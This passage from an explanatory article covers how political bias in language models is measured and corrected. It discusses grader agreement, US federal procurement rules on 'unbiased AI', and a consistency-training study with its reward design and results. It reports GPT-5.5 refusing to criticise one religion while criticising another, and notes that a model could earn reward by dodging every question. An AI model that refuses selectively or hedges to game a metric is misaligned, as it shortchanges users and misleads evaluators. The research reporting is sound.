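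Both companies rely on their own models as graders. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs for even-handedness. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But high agreement doesn't rule out shared mistakes, and the graders also differed in a way that affected the results. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. In addition, the Claude models ran with their system prompt, while GPT-5 ran without one.

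Anthropic's method of correcting political bias combines elements of more than one reading. The company regards the bias as a fault, but it tries to fix it partly through "character training", which rewards responses that fit a list of traits written in the first person. One of these is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Using a persona's traits to correct a fault is a good reason not to treat the readings as rival engineering plans, although it doesn't show that the trained character has the trait in every setting.

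A third possible target is what users perceive. Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them. This standard suits a company that wants broad trust, but users can also trust an answer because it is vague or flatters them.

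### Neutrality as a condition of purchase

Anthropic published its evaluation while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). In July 2025 President Trump had signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which requires federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", is that models should be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that they should be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

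Under the neutrality principle, developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. This is a version of the defect reading in which the developer introduces the fault deliberately. A leaning that a model picked up unintentionally from its training text doesn't seem to break this rule, and neither does a deliberate leaning that the developer discloses. Most research on political bias concerns leanings of unknown origin, so it can't easily show whether a developer has complied.

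The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget, whose director set them out in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats both principles but drops the reference to DEI. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report biased outputs. They may also ask for system prompts and the results of the vendor's own bias tests, for which the memo gives pairs of political prompts as an example. The memo sets no passing score, and it expires after two years unless the director extends it.

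Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. This is a practical problem because OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests differ, so two vendors could each document that their model is neutral but mean different things by "neutral".

Agencies are still working out how to apply the principles. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that in August 2026, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, including its "unbiased AI principles". The final clause took effect on October 19. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, describes the clause's aim as protecting government data. The Pentagon issued its own guidance supporting both principles in October, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*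 (Harper, 2026).

### Training a model to be consistent

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to remove what they call covert political bias, in which a model takes no side openly but handles comparable requests differently. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it listed many harms. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to attack any religion as a whole and offered to discuss particular doctrines and practices.

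Their test uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. Combining each pair with five request templates and four words (good, bad, right and wrong) gives 1,000 pairs of requests, such as to argue that each subject is bad. GPT-5.5 graded the responses on two measures. Sentiment consistency is how similar the framing, caveats and scepticism are within a pair. Helpfulness consistency is how directly each response does what the user asked. A model that hedges about everything scores well on sentiment consistency and badly on helpfulness consistency, while one that eagerly argues whatever it is told to can do the reverse.

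The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B on roughly 500 prompts for each measure. For the sentiment prompts, training worked like this:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning reference answer on each topic.
2. Qwen wrote its own answers.
3. Gemini placed each answer on a scale from 1 (left-leaning) to 5 (right-leaning), with 3 as the midpoint between the references, and separately scored how helpful it was.
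4. Training made answers with a high reward more probable.

The reward for these prompts was

r = r_bias × r_help

where r_bias is highest at the midpoint and r_help is zero for a useless answer. Because the two parts are multiplied, a perfectly balanced answer that helps nobody earns nothing. If they were added, Qwen could have collected half the reward by dodging every question. On the other 500 or so prompts, only helpfulness counted.

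The table compares Qwen before and after training with three commercial models. Even-handedness is the score on Anthropic's public set of paired requests. The last column gives each model's position on a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5, based on forced choices between American policy proposals.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness | Policy position |
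| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% | −8.1 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% | −5.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% | +3.0 |

The trained Qwen beat every commercial model in the study on both consistency measures. Its even-handedness rose on Anthropic's requests, which are worded quite differently from the ones in the training set, so Qwen had learned more than how to handle a few templates.

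Training also changed behaviour that had little to do with writing about politics. In one test, the model chose between outcomes that affected different numbers of people from different groups, and the researchers calculated how many lives in one group it treated as equal to one life in another. For race, the typical ratio fell from about 38 to about 3, where a ratio of 1 would mean the lives were valued equally. A supporter of the trait reading could take this as a sign that one disposition produced both the rhetoric and the choices. But Qwen may have learned to treat any two matched things alike, which would produce the same result without a shared political cause.

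The helpfulness consistency measure averages all the responses without comparing the two sides. A model that fully helped the left and half-helped the right would get 75%, and so would one that averaged 75% with each side. The even-handedness test compares them, so it is better evidence that treatment became more equal.

What counts as balanced also depends on Gemini's reference answers. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if these are skewed, the trained model will inherit the skew. Choosing the pairs takes similar judgement. Pairing systemic racism with rugged individualism, for example, assumes that a model should be equally willing to argue that either is bad, although the first term usually names a harm and the second an ideal. The paper's own list of 38 manipulation techniques includes false balance, so treating two things identically isn't always neutral. The researchers also trained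 only one fairly small model, used American and other Western topics, and studied single replies rather than long conversations.

### One score or behaviour in a named use

The same results show that a single score can be misleading. On policy choices, Grok 4.3 was the closest to zero of any model in the table, but it was by far the least even-handed. GPT-5.5 scored 90% for even-handedness but chose policies almost as far left as Biden's. The politicians' positions come from another language model that imitated them, so they are only a rough guide. Which of the three commercial models is "least biased" therefore depends on the measure. Claude Opus 4.7 does best on sentiment consistency, GPT-5.5 on helpfulness consistency, and Grok 4.3 on closeness to zero in policy.

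Averages can also hide a trade-off. Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website. Sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average barely changed, from 51.8% to 51.6%. This trade-off may also explain why Hall's prompt could win users' trust while a similar approach looks ineffective here, since an answer can seem fairer because it commits to less.

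Even an accurate percentage can mislead readers who don't know what it is a percentage of. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If, hypothetically, one response in 200 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 2% of political responses showed signs of bias.

A single score would be most useful on the trait reading, but even-handedness and policy position are only weakly related in the table above, so a score for one could not replace a score for the other. On the defect and persona readings, it is more natural to describe a model only in a specific use, such as "drafting letters to politicians in English, with this system prompt". Vought's memo takes a similar approach when it says that truthfulness will probably matter more than ideological neutrality for a tool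 that summarises cybersecurity incidents. For now this seems the safer practice, because a buyer who needs a letter-writing assistant learns more from a few hundred of its letters than from its position on a political map.

### What a study should report

Ye and colleagues consider studies that only administer a scale and report the score to have limited scientific value. The following details would let supporters of any reading use the results:

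- the exact model version and date, the system prompt, the sampling settings, and whether search or memory was on;
- every wording, language and answer order, with the spread of results across them and across repeated runs;
- the number of refusals, neutral answers and unusable answers, and how the researchers scored them;
- results for each statement and its reversed version, so that readers can separate a political stance from a habit of agreeing;
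- the standard or group of people used for comparison, and how the result changes with another reasonable choice;
- any character or user described in the prompt, along with results when the prompt describes neither;
- who or what graded the answers, and how often people agreed with the grades;
- behaviour on a realistic task in a separate conversation;
- for a correction, separate before-and-after scores for slant, helpfulness and accuracy, including on tests that played no part in the training.
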